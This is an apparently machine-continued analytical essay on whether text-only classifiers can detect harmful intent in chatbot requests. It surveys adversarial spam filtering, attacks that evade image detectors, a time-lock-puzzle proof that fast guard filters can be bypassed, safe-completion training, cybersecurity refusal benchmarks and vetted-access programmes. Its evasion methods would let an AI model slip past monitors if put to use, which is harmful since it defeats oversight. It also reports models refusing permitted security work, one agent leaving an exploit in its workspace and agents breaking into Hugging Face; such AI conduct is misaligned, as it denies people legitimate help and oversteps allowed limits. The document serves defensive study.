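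Colorado's courts had upheld a stalking conviction by asking how a reasonable person would understand the messages. The Supreme Court sent the case back, holding that the constitutional protection of speech requires proof that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening his statements were. It is enough to show that he consciously ignored a substantial risk that they would be taken as threats. According to the news site SCOTUSblog, Justice Kagan reasoned that a purely objective test would also deter people from saying things that weren't threats, for fear of being misunderstood. Similarly, nurses or novelists might stop asking a chatbot certain questions if they learned that those questions got their accounts flagged.

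A classifier trained on annotators' labels roughly applies the standard in the Elonis jury instruction, because it predicts how a reasonable reader would take a message. That prediction is useful, but it doesn't establish what the writer intended. The comparison has limits, because Elonis was sentenced to three years and eight months in prison, whereas a user whose request a chatbot refuses only goes without an answer. The Court also noted in its opinion that civil courts routinely use the reasonable-person standard. An operator probably needs much less proof to decline a request than to ban a user or call the police.

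### How well readers judge motives

If a classifier learns to read as people do, it matters how well people can judge motives from a message, but there is little direct evidence on this. *Let Them Down Easy!* gave people neutral queries with different motives, but it did not measure how well they could judge those motives from the text.

Each of the study's 480 participants sent two queries to each of four chatbots, adopting an assigned motive that was innocent for one query and malicious for the other. The chatbot either complied fully or held back in one of four ways, ranging from a flat refusal to "partial compliance", a vague, general answer that never openly refuses. Participants then rated the exchange on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and whether the chatbot had behaved appropriately. Across 3,840 exchanges, the motive explained almost none of the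 variation in the ratings. The ratings depended most on whether the response matched what the participant expected, and people preferred full compliance whichever motive they had.

The participants didn't have to guess anyone's motive, because the researchers had told them what it was. The study therefore shows that people playing a malicious user like getting answers about as much as people playing an honest one, but not whether an onlooker could have told the two groups apart. The researchers also couldn't confirm that participants stayed in character, and if many didn't, the study would understate the effect of motive.

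Participants' opinions about what the chatbot should have done depended strongly on what it had actually done, even after controlling for motive. An operator who trained an intent detector on such ratings would mostly be teaching it which responses people had come to expect.

The study concludes that designers should concentrate on writing better refusals instead of detecting intent. Its findings support improving refusals more strongly than they support neglecting detection. Partial compliance reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, and an operator can use it without knowing who is asking. For the painkiller question, it might mean explaining that some painkillers raise the risk of bleeding and suggesting a pharmacist. The carer would get less than she needed, but she would probably be less annoyed than by a flat refusal. The researchers accept that accurate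 detection would still be valuable, because it would direct refusals at the right users.

They also gave the queries to nine language models, first alone and then with each motive stated. The models often complied when the motive was innocent and held back when it was malicious. They also adjusted their answers on a second set of 440 queries that look harmful but have an innocent explanation, although they refused more of these overall. So models can use a motive when the text contains one, but the user writes that text. The nephew can say he is a carer, and if every hostile user copies the honest explanation, the longer message distinguishes hostile users from honest ones no better than the short one did.

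The annotators in the study by Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues saw only the prompt, but their moderate agreement is hard to interpret because two annotators can agree on what the user wants and disagree about whether it counts as harmful. Stronger agreement wouldn't prove much either. Six annotators reading the painkiller question would probably all call it innocent, and they would be wrong every time a nephew had sent it.

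### How much the words can reveal

Defenders of text-only detection can reply that inconclusive evidence can still be useful. If a message makes up ten times as large a share of hostile traffic as of honest traffic, seeing it multiplies the odds that the sender is hostile by ten. A message that makes up the same share of both leaves the odds unchanged, as in the example of the carer and the nephew. Most messages presumably fall between these two cases.

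This reply can be made exact. Let P(x) be the share of honest messages that consist of the text x, and let Q(x) be the same share for hostile messages. A text-only detector in effect picks a set S of texts to flag. Its detection rate is the sum of Q(x) over that set, and its false-positive rate is the sum of P(x) over the same set, so

detection rate − false-positive rate = Σ ( Q(x) − P(x) ), summed over the texts x in S

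The terms are positive for texts that are more common in hostile traffic and negative for texts that are more common in honest traffic. The best possible set contains every text with a positive term and none with a negative one. Therefore

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ Σ ( Q(x) − P(x) ), summed over all x where Q(x) > P(x)

Statisticians call the quantity on the right the total variation distance between P and Q. It is 0 when honest and hostile people send the same messages in the same proportions, and 1 when the two groups have no messages in common. The limit also holds for a detector that flags some texts only part of the time, because this multiplies each term by a number between 0 and 1. It holds for an activation probe too, as long as the model behind it reads only the message.

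When the distance is 0, the detection rate equals the false-positive rate, so the detector does no better than chance. A detector's results also give a minimum for the distance. For instance, LlamaGuard's detection and false-positive rates of 96% and 6% on the paired requests of Xin, Chen and colleagues imply a distance of at least 0.9 between the harmful and harmless requests, ignoring sampling error. But those two sets of requests differ in what they ask for. To estimate the distance between messages from people with different aims, researchers would need messages from senders whose aims they had checked in some other way, which datasets rarely include.

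Even when the distance is large, a detector can fail a small group of honest users. Suppose that all attackers write like security professionals, and that 1% of honest messages come from security professionals. The distance is then 0.99. A detector that flags everything in that style catches every attack with a false-positive rate of only 1%, but it also flags every message the professionals send. Adjusting the threshold would not help them, because attackers' messages match theirs. They need some way to show who they are, which is the reason for offering verified users separate access.

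The distance can also be small. Suppose that 90% of hostile messages are drawn from P, just as honest messages are, and the other 10% are overt messages that no honest person would send. Only the overt messages are more common in hostile traffic, so the distance is 0.1. A detector with no false positives can't flag anything that honest people send, so it catches at most 10% of hostile messages. If the operator accepts a false-positive rate of 5%, the best detector catches the overt messages and 5% of the rest, for a total of 14.5%. The highest possible AUC is 0.55, because a detector can rank the overt messages above all honest ones but can rank the other hostile messages no better than chance.

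These figures are for single messages, and an attacker may have to send many. If each message independently has a 10% chance of being overt, the chance that at least one out of 20 is overt is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A detector that is nearly useless on one message would therefore catch most attackers at some point. This is a strong argument for the usefulness of text, but a strictly text-only classifier would block the overt message and let the attacker's other messages through, since it has no record that they came from the same person. To do more, the operator has to link messages to accounts. False positives also accumulate. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, an honest user who sends 20 messages has about an 18% chance of being flagged at least once.

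The calculation also assumes that every attacker is equally careless. If instead half of them never write an overt message and the other half write one 20% of the time, overt messages still make up 10% of hostile traffic, so a test on single messages would give the same results as before. But after 20 messages, the detector has caught only about 49% of the attackers. That is nearly all of the careless ones, and more messages won't expose the careful ones.

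A classifier with no false positives cannot detect an attacker who never writes an overt message, however many messages he sends. He can keep avoiding overt messages only if ordinary ones get him what he wants. The nephew can do this because he only needs to ask the carer's question, but Graham's spammer eventually has to mention the product.

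## The view that an adapting attacker can evade any fixed detector

Graham's spammer has to mention the product, but he can choose how, and he can send another version when the filter blocks one. Many security researchers think this ability to adapt matters more than a detector's score on known attacks. If the detector never changes, the attacker can keep trying until he finds a text that gets past it and still achieves his goal. This argument holds only if such a text exists and the attacker can find it with little enough effort to make the attack worthwhile. Researchers have studied both conditions since the early days of spam filtering.

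### Spam filtering as a game

Most machine-learning methods assume that the data won't change in response to the classifier. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that this assumption fails for spam, because spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter. They modelled the contest as a game between the filter's owner and the spammer. The owner loses a little when spam gets through and much more when the filter blocks a real email. The spammer gains from each spam that arrives but loses something with every change he makes, since changes tend to weaken the sales pitch.

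Their filter, a close relative of Graham's, adds up a weight for each word and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. If a spam exceeds the threshold by a margin g, the spammer's best plan is to pick the changes that

minimise Σ cᵢ, subject to Σ dᵢ ≥ g

where cᵢ is the cost of change i and dᵢ is how far it lowers the total. He makes the changes only if they cost less than he gains from getting the message through. This puts Graham's economic argument into mathematical form, since a beatable filter still works if beating it costs more than the spam earns.

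Dalvi and colleagues tested a spam filter against a simulated spammer, using 2,412 ordinary emails and 481 spams. The filter missed 94 spams when they were unaltered and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. They then built a filter that estimates, for each innocent-looking email, how likely a spammer would be to produce it by altering another message. Against the same attack, this filter missed only 93 spams. It also blocked no real emails, whereas the original had blocked two, because a spammer who disguises every message no longer sends blatant spam, so a real email that happens to look blatant is less suspicious. When the spammer could swap words for synonyms, the new filter missed 164 spams and the original missed 408, so the new filter did not fully restore the accuracy achieved on unaltered spam.

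These results are encouraging for defenders, but the new filter had a large advantage because it was given the spammer's costs and the method he would use. Dalvi and colleagues accept that neither side would know this much in practice, though each could probably make a rough guess.

They also ran the word-adding game for many rounds, and it never settled. The filter learned to treat words that helped the spammer in one round as signs of spam in the next, so he dropped them, and the filter then stopped treating them as signs of spam. Its performance alternated between two levels, but it beat the plain filter in every round.

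Piet and colleagues tested weekly retraining on jailbreaks that changed over time, but not in response to the detector. Dalvi and colleagues warn that methods for keeping up with such change don't solve the problem of attackers adapting to the detector.

### Learning a filter by testing it

Real spammers rarely know a filter's weights, as Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected. But a spammer can open an account behind the filter, send himself messages and see which arrive. Lowd and Meek worked out how many of these queries he would need to find a cheap message that gets through. They measure the cost of a message x by how far it departs from x*, the one he would most like to send:

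cost(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i, such as whether a certain word is present, and aᵢ is the cost of changing it.

Their main theorems cover linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the spam filters above do. If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get as close as he likes to the lowest possible cost with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If each feature is a yes or a no and every change has the same cost, he can find a message that costs at most twice the minimum, again with polynomially many queries.

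With yes-or-no features, even determining whether a given feature can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always works. The attacker still succeeds without understanding the filter, because he needs only one message that takes little effort to produce and gets through.

Lowd and Meek tested this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by hand by their recipients. Given a list of 1,000 common English words, the simulated attacker needed a median of about 25,000 queries and 34 word changes against one filter, and about 10,000 queries and 12 changes against the other. Across all the tests, more than half of the attacker's messages needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. These figures exclude the 16% to 28% of runs, depending on the filter, in which the search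 never started.

Some classifiers are much harder to search. Lowd and Meek describe one that lets through only two messages. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of possibilities. Such a filter would be impractical for email, but it shows that queries alone don't defeat every conceivable detector. The theorems also assume that the attacker can set each feature freely. An attacker can choose the words in an email but can't set a language model's activations one by one, so the theorems don't carry over directly even to a simple linear probe.

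An operator could also notice an account that sends itself 10,000 variations on an advertisement, or could change the filter before the attacker finishes. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of the current filter would help against a retrained one. The defender can also choose at random among several defences, so that the attacker can't prepare for a particular one. Dritsoula et al. (2017) note that the equilibrium involves such randomisation in most of the security games researchers had studied. They add that finding the best classifier against an adaptive attacker with realistic goals was an open problem.

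### Ten detectors of altered images

Much of the case for distrusting fixed detectors comes from work on images. In the 2010s, researchers found they could make a neural network misclassify a picture by changing it so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples. Attempts to make networks classify them correctly mostly failed, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead.

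Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors from seven recent papers. They considered attackers who don't know a detector is present, attackers who know everything about it, and attackers who know how its designers trained it but can't examine it. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed even when the attacker didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the designers had. All ten failed when the attacker knew about the detector and took it into account.

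One detector caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who did know about it succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average. The best of the ten detectors runs the network many times with random parts switched off and rejects a picture if the answers vary. To evade it, attacks on small colour photographs needed changes about five times as large, though people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only detector they hadn't completely broken, and thought randomisation was the most promising direction for further work.

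Their first attack on that detector failed, since the detector still caught 60% of the altered pictures. They worked out why, redesigned the attack and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have reported that the detector withstood an attacker who had full knowledge of it. A defence may therefore survive an adaptive attack only because the attack was weak, so readers of such a result need to know how hard the attackers tried.

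Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who proposes a detector should attack it with the strongest known methods and show that an attacker who knows about it still fails. They also ask for the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, tests on more than one dataset, and published code, which seven of the ten detectors lacked.

They concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. This is probably less true of text. A jailbreak has to convey a request that the model can follow, which leaves the attacker less freedom than with an image, where many tiny pixel changes might fool the network. But a request can take many forms, and a classifier trained on some of them may miss the rest. The retrained classifier of Piet and colleagues, for example, caught few of the jailbreaks from two automated methods it was not trained on.

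### Why a strong detection claim is a large claim

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference in difficulty between detection and classification is smaller than it looks. Detection looks easier because a detector only has to notice that someone has tampered with a picture, without working out what the picture originally showed.

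Suppose a detector either labels a picture or rejects it. It is robust at distance ε for a picture x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε of x. Tramèr shows how to turn this detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2. The classifier first runs the detector on the altered picture y. If the detector labels y, the classifier uses that label. Otherwise, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of y for one that the detector labels, and uses that picture's label.

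The search always succeeds if y is within ε/2 of the original x, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different picture z, but then

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so z is within ε of the original, where the detector never accepts a picture and gives it the wrong label. The classifier therefore gets the right answer. Engineers use the same principle in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

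The search could take impossibly long, so this isn't a practical way to build a classifier. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of training data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. A claim to detect alterations up to size ε should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to classify correctly under alterations up to size ε/2. A robust classifier can also be converted into a robust detector, though a slow one.

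Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One reported 75% accuracy against alterations up to size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against alterations up to half that size. The best real classifier managed only 30% at that smaller size. Either the designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough or the attacks they tested against were too weak. Tramèr thinks weak attacks are the more likely explanation, partly because most of the designers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks and others later broke several of the detectors.

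The proof doesn't carry over neatly to text. It needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the first step in the formula above, and texts a small distance apart must have the same right answer. Counting edited words gives a proper distance, but adding "not" can reverse a request, while a complete paraphrase can leave its meaning unchanged. Researchers have not agreed on a distance within which a text keeps its meaning. Tramèr notes that even for images, the usual way of measuring a sticker placed over part of a picture breaks the triangle inequality.

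*Position* (2025), a paper on the state of adversarial machine learning, argues that security problems for language models in general are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the older problems with attacks on images. Progress had been slow even on small changes to images, where researchers agreed on what counted as a successful attack.

Tramèr's result still suggests that a developer who reports near-perfect detection of disguised harmful requests should be able to explain how the classifier achieves it. A small classifier that recognised every disguised version of a harmful request would arguably be close to recovering the request behind the disguise, which is hard for a model of that size.

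### A limit from cryptography

Attackers have broken many detectors, but that doesn't prove they will break the next one. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used methods from cryptography to look for a proof that some filters must fail.

They consider an operator who puts a filter in front of a powerful language model. The filter's designers can train it on any data and test prompts on the model, but once deployed, the filter has no access to the model's internals and runs much faster than the model. It must also accept nearly all prompts from a source G, which can produce many different harmless prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

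Their main theorem is that for any such G, there exist a model M′ and a second source of prompts, G′, whose prompts can make M′ produce harmful output, but no filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell them apart from G's prompts. Such a filter's detection rate on G′ therefore almost equals its false-positive rate on G.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a way of locking a message so that anyone can lock it quickly, but opening it takes a set number of steps, one after another, which extra processors can't speed up. In the best-known version, opening the puzzle means computing

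r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes has a shortcut, while everyone else apparently has to square a number t times in a row. Cryptographers generally believe that such puzzles exist, but they have not proved it.

In the proof, G′ produces prompts that look like those from G but hide an instruction inside a puzzle, and Ball and colleagues design M′ to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. They choose t so that the model has time for all the steps and the filter doesn't. The proof therefore depends on the gap in computing power, because a filter with as much time as the model could solve the puzzle, read the instruction and block the prompt.

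A gap like this is common in practice. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the version Ball and colleagues published a year later, notes that Meta's Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models it might guard. A cascade doesn't necessarily close the gap. If its first stage is a small external classifier, a prompt that this classifier doesn't flag never reaches the larger one.

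The earlier version also argues that a filter as powerful as the model would be pointless, since the operator could use the filter in place of the model, and someone would still have to make sure the filter was safe. This is less convincing when a company guards its own model, because it could reasonably run a second copy as a judge with a narrower task if it were willing to pay for roughly twice the computation.

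The theorem limits only fast filters, whereas the total variation bound applies to any detector because it depends on how much the text itself reveals. The model in the proof recognises the concealed instructions, so a detector with enough time could separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, and the total variation distance between them is close to 1. No amount of computing would help in the case of the carer and the nephew.

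### How far the theorem reaches

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reported that jailbreaks will always exist if developers spend less computing power on safety than on capability. This claim goes further than the theorem, which shows only that some models have this weakness. Ball and colleagues built the model M′ for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may seem contrived. The proof does not rule out a fast filter that works well for a particular commercial model.

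They reply that an outside body, such as a regulator, may have to filter a model without seeing inside it, and would need a filter that works for every model. A single counterexample is enough to rule out such a filter. Gluch told Quanta Magazine that they had set out to learn whether anyone could align language models externally "without understanding how they work inside", and that the answer was no. This is correct if it means that no external method can guarantee alignment for all models. A company that trained the model it guards is in a better position, because it can study that model and test the filter on it.

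Ball and colleagues also point out that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked contrived have caused real losses. In 2016, for example, an attacker used a supposedly theoretical flaw in Ethereum smart contracts to steal more than $60 million. This is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show how often contrived flaws turn out to matter, because people rarely remember the ones that didn't. In their own small experiments, many known jailbreaks got past two guard models, but ordinary classification mistakes could also explain that result.

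The theorem covers only filters outside the model. An activation probe reads the model's internal activations, so it might recognise an instruction once the model has unlocked it. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't guarantee safety and that auditors should have access to a model's weights. Their result gives some support to Anthropic's decision to replace the first-stage classifier with a probe, although it doesn't prove that any probe would work.

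The theorem also doesn't show how often such prompts arise. It describes the worst case, which an operator could go years without encountering. It doesn't apply to a system that accepts only a short list of prompts, such as a bank's chatbot with a fixed menu, because the proof requires a varied source of harmless prompts.

Two of their other theorems cover filters that may take longer to run than the model but still run in polynomial time. In both, the model helps the attacker, either by sharing a secret key with him or by publishing a key he can use. These theorems are relevant if someone has deliberately built such a model, but much less so when a user is trying to jailbreak an ordinary one.

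Another theorem concerns filters that read the answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove that for any model, there are a second model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's harmless ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) has since restated this result in a more general cryptographic framework. The result applies where harm is very hard to judge, as with a business plan whose effects appear years later. Ball and colleagues note that if people can easily recognise a harmful answer, an output filter is easy to build.

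### Newer limits and average errors

In a later paper, *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue that safety training usually makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible, and that a filter with limited computing power won't catch all the rest. Even if this is right, the remaining share could be one in ten or one in a billion. In their experiments, the rate of harmful answers fell as they gave the filters more computation, then levelled off above zero. But they measured harm mainly by looking for keywords, so the remainder may include harmless answers that contain those keywords. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that better filters couldn't reduce the rate further.

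Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, take a different approach that ignores computing time. They assume a model that can produce any finite text, and a policy that divides texts into forbidden and permitted. They prove that an error-free guard exists if and only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on all programs that would ever perform a harmful action, because an algorithm that enforced that ban exactly would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. For a policy like that, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts.

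A guard can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely. Amer and colleagues show this by choosing a finite set of texts that covers all but a tiny share δ of the model's output. A guard that passes only the permitted texts in that set never lets a forbidden text through, and it blocks a permitted one with probability less than δ. The theorem doesn't apply to a model with a maximum answer length, because a perfect guard then exists in principle, though it might be impractical to find or run.

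A low average error doesn't protect an operator from someone who goes looking for the errors. Amer and colleagues express this with a simple bound. If a share α of uses comes from attackers, an attacker succeeds with probability σ, and each success does damage of at least λ, then

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

however accurate the guard is on average. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and does at least $1,000 of damage when he does. The operator then loses at least five cents per use, even if the guard almost never errs on ordinary traffic. Making the guard harder to beat lowers σ. It may also lower α, because some attackers, like the spammers in the game of Dalvi and colleagues, will give up once an attack costs more than it earns.

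## The view that systems should judge outputs, users and records instead

The bound above also contains λ, the damage a successful attack does. An operator who can't tell the carer from the nephew can still limit λ by controlling what the system returns to either of them.

People who favour this approach think operators shouldn't try to guess an author's aim from one message, because they usually have better evidence. An operator can check the answer before anyone sees it, find out who the user is, or look at what the same user has asked before. For the painkiller question, it could give everyone a general warning, give a registered pharmacist more detail, or notice that the nephew asked last week how soon an inheritance pays out.

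### Training a model on the safety of its answers

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI changed its safety training to focus on the model's answer instead of the user's prompt. Earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the intent the prompt implied, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 fully answered one phrasing of a request but refused another phrasing of the same request.

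The newer method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, has two stages. In the first, a model receives a prompt with the safety policy for that subject and reasons about the policy before it answers. It can answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a reason and some alternatives. Another model discards unsafe examples. Engineers then fine-tune a model on the remaining answers, with the policy text removed from the prompts, so the model learns to apply the policy from memory.

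In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and receives a reward for each:

reward = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. The safety score is 1 for an answer that follows the policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for a minor one.

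As an invented example, suppose a full answer to a dual-use request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general answer scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying each pair of scores gives rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the general answer. If the scores were added instead, the full answer would earn 1.2, more than the flat refusal's 1.1. When they are multiplied, a severe safety violation keeps the reward low however helpful the answer is.

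OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit activity. Under the old policy, the test was whether a prompt sought advice on wrongdoing or came too close to seeking it. The test is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model can give a broad overview of the methods car thieves use, for example. Intent matters only if a user says outright that he wants to hurt someone, in which case the model should refuse even information that the policy otherwise allows. This seems sensible, because honest people rarely claim harmful intent, though attackers often hide it.

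### Results by type of prompt

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, and by comparing two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Each model answered about 9,000 anonymised ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects, four times per prompt. A reasoning model graded each answer as safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also sorted the prompts by apparent intent, using only their text.

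| Type of prompt | Matched pair, new training against old | GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer, slightly more helpful | 9 percentage points safer, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, over 1 point more helpful | 10 percentage points safer, more helpful |

The matched pair is better evidence for the method than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, which differ in many other ways. The largest gain, in helpfulness on malicious prompts, partly reflects the scoring scale, because a model that adds some safety advice to a flat refusal raises its score from 1 to 2. On malicious prompts about illicit activity, the new training made the smaller model slightly less safe, though its failures were probably milder.

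Human reviewers reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the newly trained smaller model's answers safe, compared with 87% of its counterpart's. In side-by-side comparisons, they found the newly trained model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and its counterpart's more helpful 30% of the time. The method also seems to make the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

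The carer and the nephew still receive the same answer, but the operator no longer has to either help both fully or help neither, so each mistake is less serious. Experts lose the most. A general answer may satisfy someone who is curious, but a toxicologist or a penetration tester probably knows the general part already.

### Rules based on technical content

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose that operators decide what to refuse by weighing what a request would contribute to attack and defence. The security practitioners they worked with labelled prompts while ignoring any purpose the user stated.

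The framework rates five things:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much expertise the task takes
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users make such requests

A model that scans code for common flaws contributes little to an attack. It contributes much more if it writes exploits for those flaws, and it carries out nearly the whole attack if it finds vulnerable targets and attacks them. An operator can use the ratings to set a policy that suits its tolerance for risk. The strictest policy in the paper allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit.

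The ratings can separate requests that older classifications treat alike. One prompt is a request for instructions on how to make a program start automatically on Windows, and another is the same request for a Cisco network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same category, but Linder and colleagues rate the Cisco request as riskier, more technically demanding and less common among legitimate users.

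They also found that three leading models refused a request with a malicious preamble but complied when the same actions were requested with a different preamble. They treat this as an inconsistency, which it is if the aim is to limit what the model does. But ignoring an open admission of malice discards good evidence, and OpenAI's exception for stated intent handles this better. The case for content rules is stronger when the aim is to stop users from persuading a model to give dangerous help.

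The five ratings also depend on judgement. Linder and colleagues describe the frequency rating as highly subjective because experts base it on the places they have worked. The researchers leave open how to label prompts automatically, and they accept that rating prompts one at a time can miss an attack split into many small requests.

### How well current systems apply content rules

In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) measured how ten models handle this boundary. For 430 vulnerable programs, they asked the models in separate sessions for an analysis of the flaw, a proof of concept showing that the flaw is real, and an exploit that uses it to do damage. The benchmark counts every analysis as safe and every exploit as risky.

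Proofs of concept fall in between, so three security experts rated how close each one would bring an attacker to a working attack. A level 1 proof only shows that the flaw is reachable, while a level 4 proof does the damage itself or would after a trivial change. In the main results, levels 1 and 2 count as safe. Pairs of experts gave the same level only 52.5% of the time, but they agreed on whether a task counted as safe 82.4% of the time.

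Saebo and colleagues tested the scale by giving two models finished proofs of concept and asking for exploits. With a level 4 proof of concept, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without one. At level 3, its successes rose only from 14 to 17 out of 24. The scale therefore seems to reflect real differences in how much a proof of concept helps, even though experts often disagree about the exact level.

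Seven of the ten models were closed-weight, meaning users can reach them only through a company's service. Five of these refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. They refused all 157 low-risk proofs of concept. Opus 4.8 refused low-risk proofs more often than high-risk ones (93.0% versus 75.8%).

The benchmark's main score adds the share of safe requests a model helps with to the share of risky requests it refuses, then subtracts 1. If a refusal counts as a flag, this is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. A rule that allows every analysis and refuses everything else, regardless of how dangerous a particular proof of concept is, would help with 430 of 587 safe requests and refuse all 703 risky ones, for a score of 0.733. The best model in the test, GPT-6 Astra, scored slightly lower, at 0.724.

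Filters run by the providers, including automatic switches to a less capable model, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. In 12 cases, the refusal came after the model had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace, so an operator who judges outputs also has to check the files an agent writes before it answers.

Telling the model who was asking didn't reliably help. On 50 of the tasks, Saebo and colleagues added a sentence that presented the user as a student, a company's security engineer, a penetration tester with a client, or someone testing AI models. Three of five models behaved almost the same. Opus 5.5 helped with fewer safe requests, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky ones. Anyone can write the same sentence, so neither change is an improvement.

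The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each refused at most ten of 1,290 requests and completed between 59% and 64% of the risky tasks. Attackers can switch to such models, which weakens the case for strict rules on closed models, at least for tasks that an open model can do. Defenders can also use open models when closed ones refuse. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Saebo and colleagues, leading AI agents refused to help with important parts of the response, so Hugging Face used open-weight models.

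Companies already restrict outputs by content. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic let Claude Opus 5 look for flaws in source code but blocked it from penetration testing and writing exploits. Penetration testers do both as part of their job, so the rule blocks their work no matter how accurately a classifier applies it.

### Vetted access

In February 2026, OpenAI began a programme that gives some users fewer refusals based on identity and trust. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who plans to fix the flaws or to exploit them, which is close to the argument about the carer and the nephew. OpenAI acknowledged that, because of this ambiguity, restrictions meant to prevent harm had got in the way of good-faith work. The programme uses identity in addition to classifiers.

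Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI then divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes the company's admission that its safeguards could "also block legitimate defensive work". Red also includes models trained specifically for security. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the newest of these models, which requires separate approval. OpenAI trained it to stay within the scope researchers set, a useful precaution because an approved tester can still stray outside the systems a client has agreed to let them test.

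Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Project Glasswing would let companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with roughly 40 organisations that maintain critical software, use the model for defence. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company held the model back because it knew of no developer with safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. Anthropic now vets applicants for less restricted models through a three-tier Cyber Verification Program.

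| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Organisations |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users |
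| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Attack testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users |

Both companies keep some restrictions on approved users. OpenAI reduces refusals only when someone switches that setting on for a request. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier of its *Cyber Verification Program*, including extortion and any request with stated malicious intent. It also warns approved users that its classifiers may still block permitted work.

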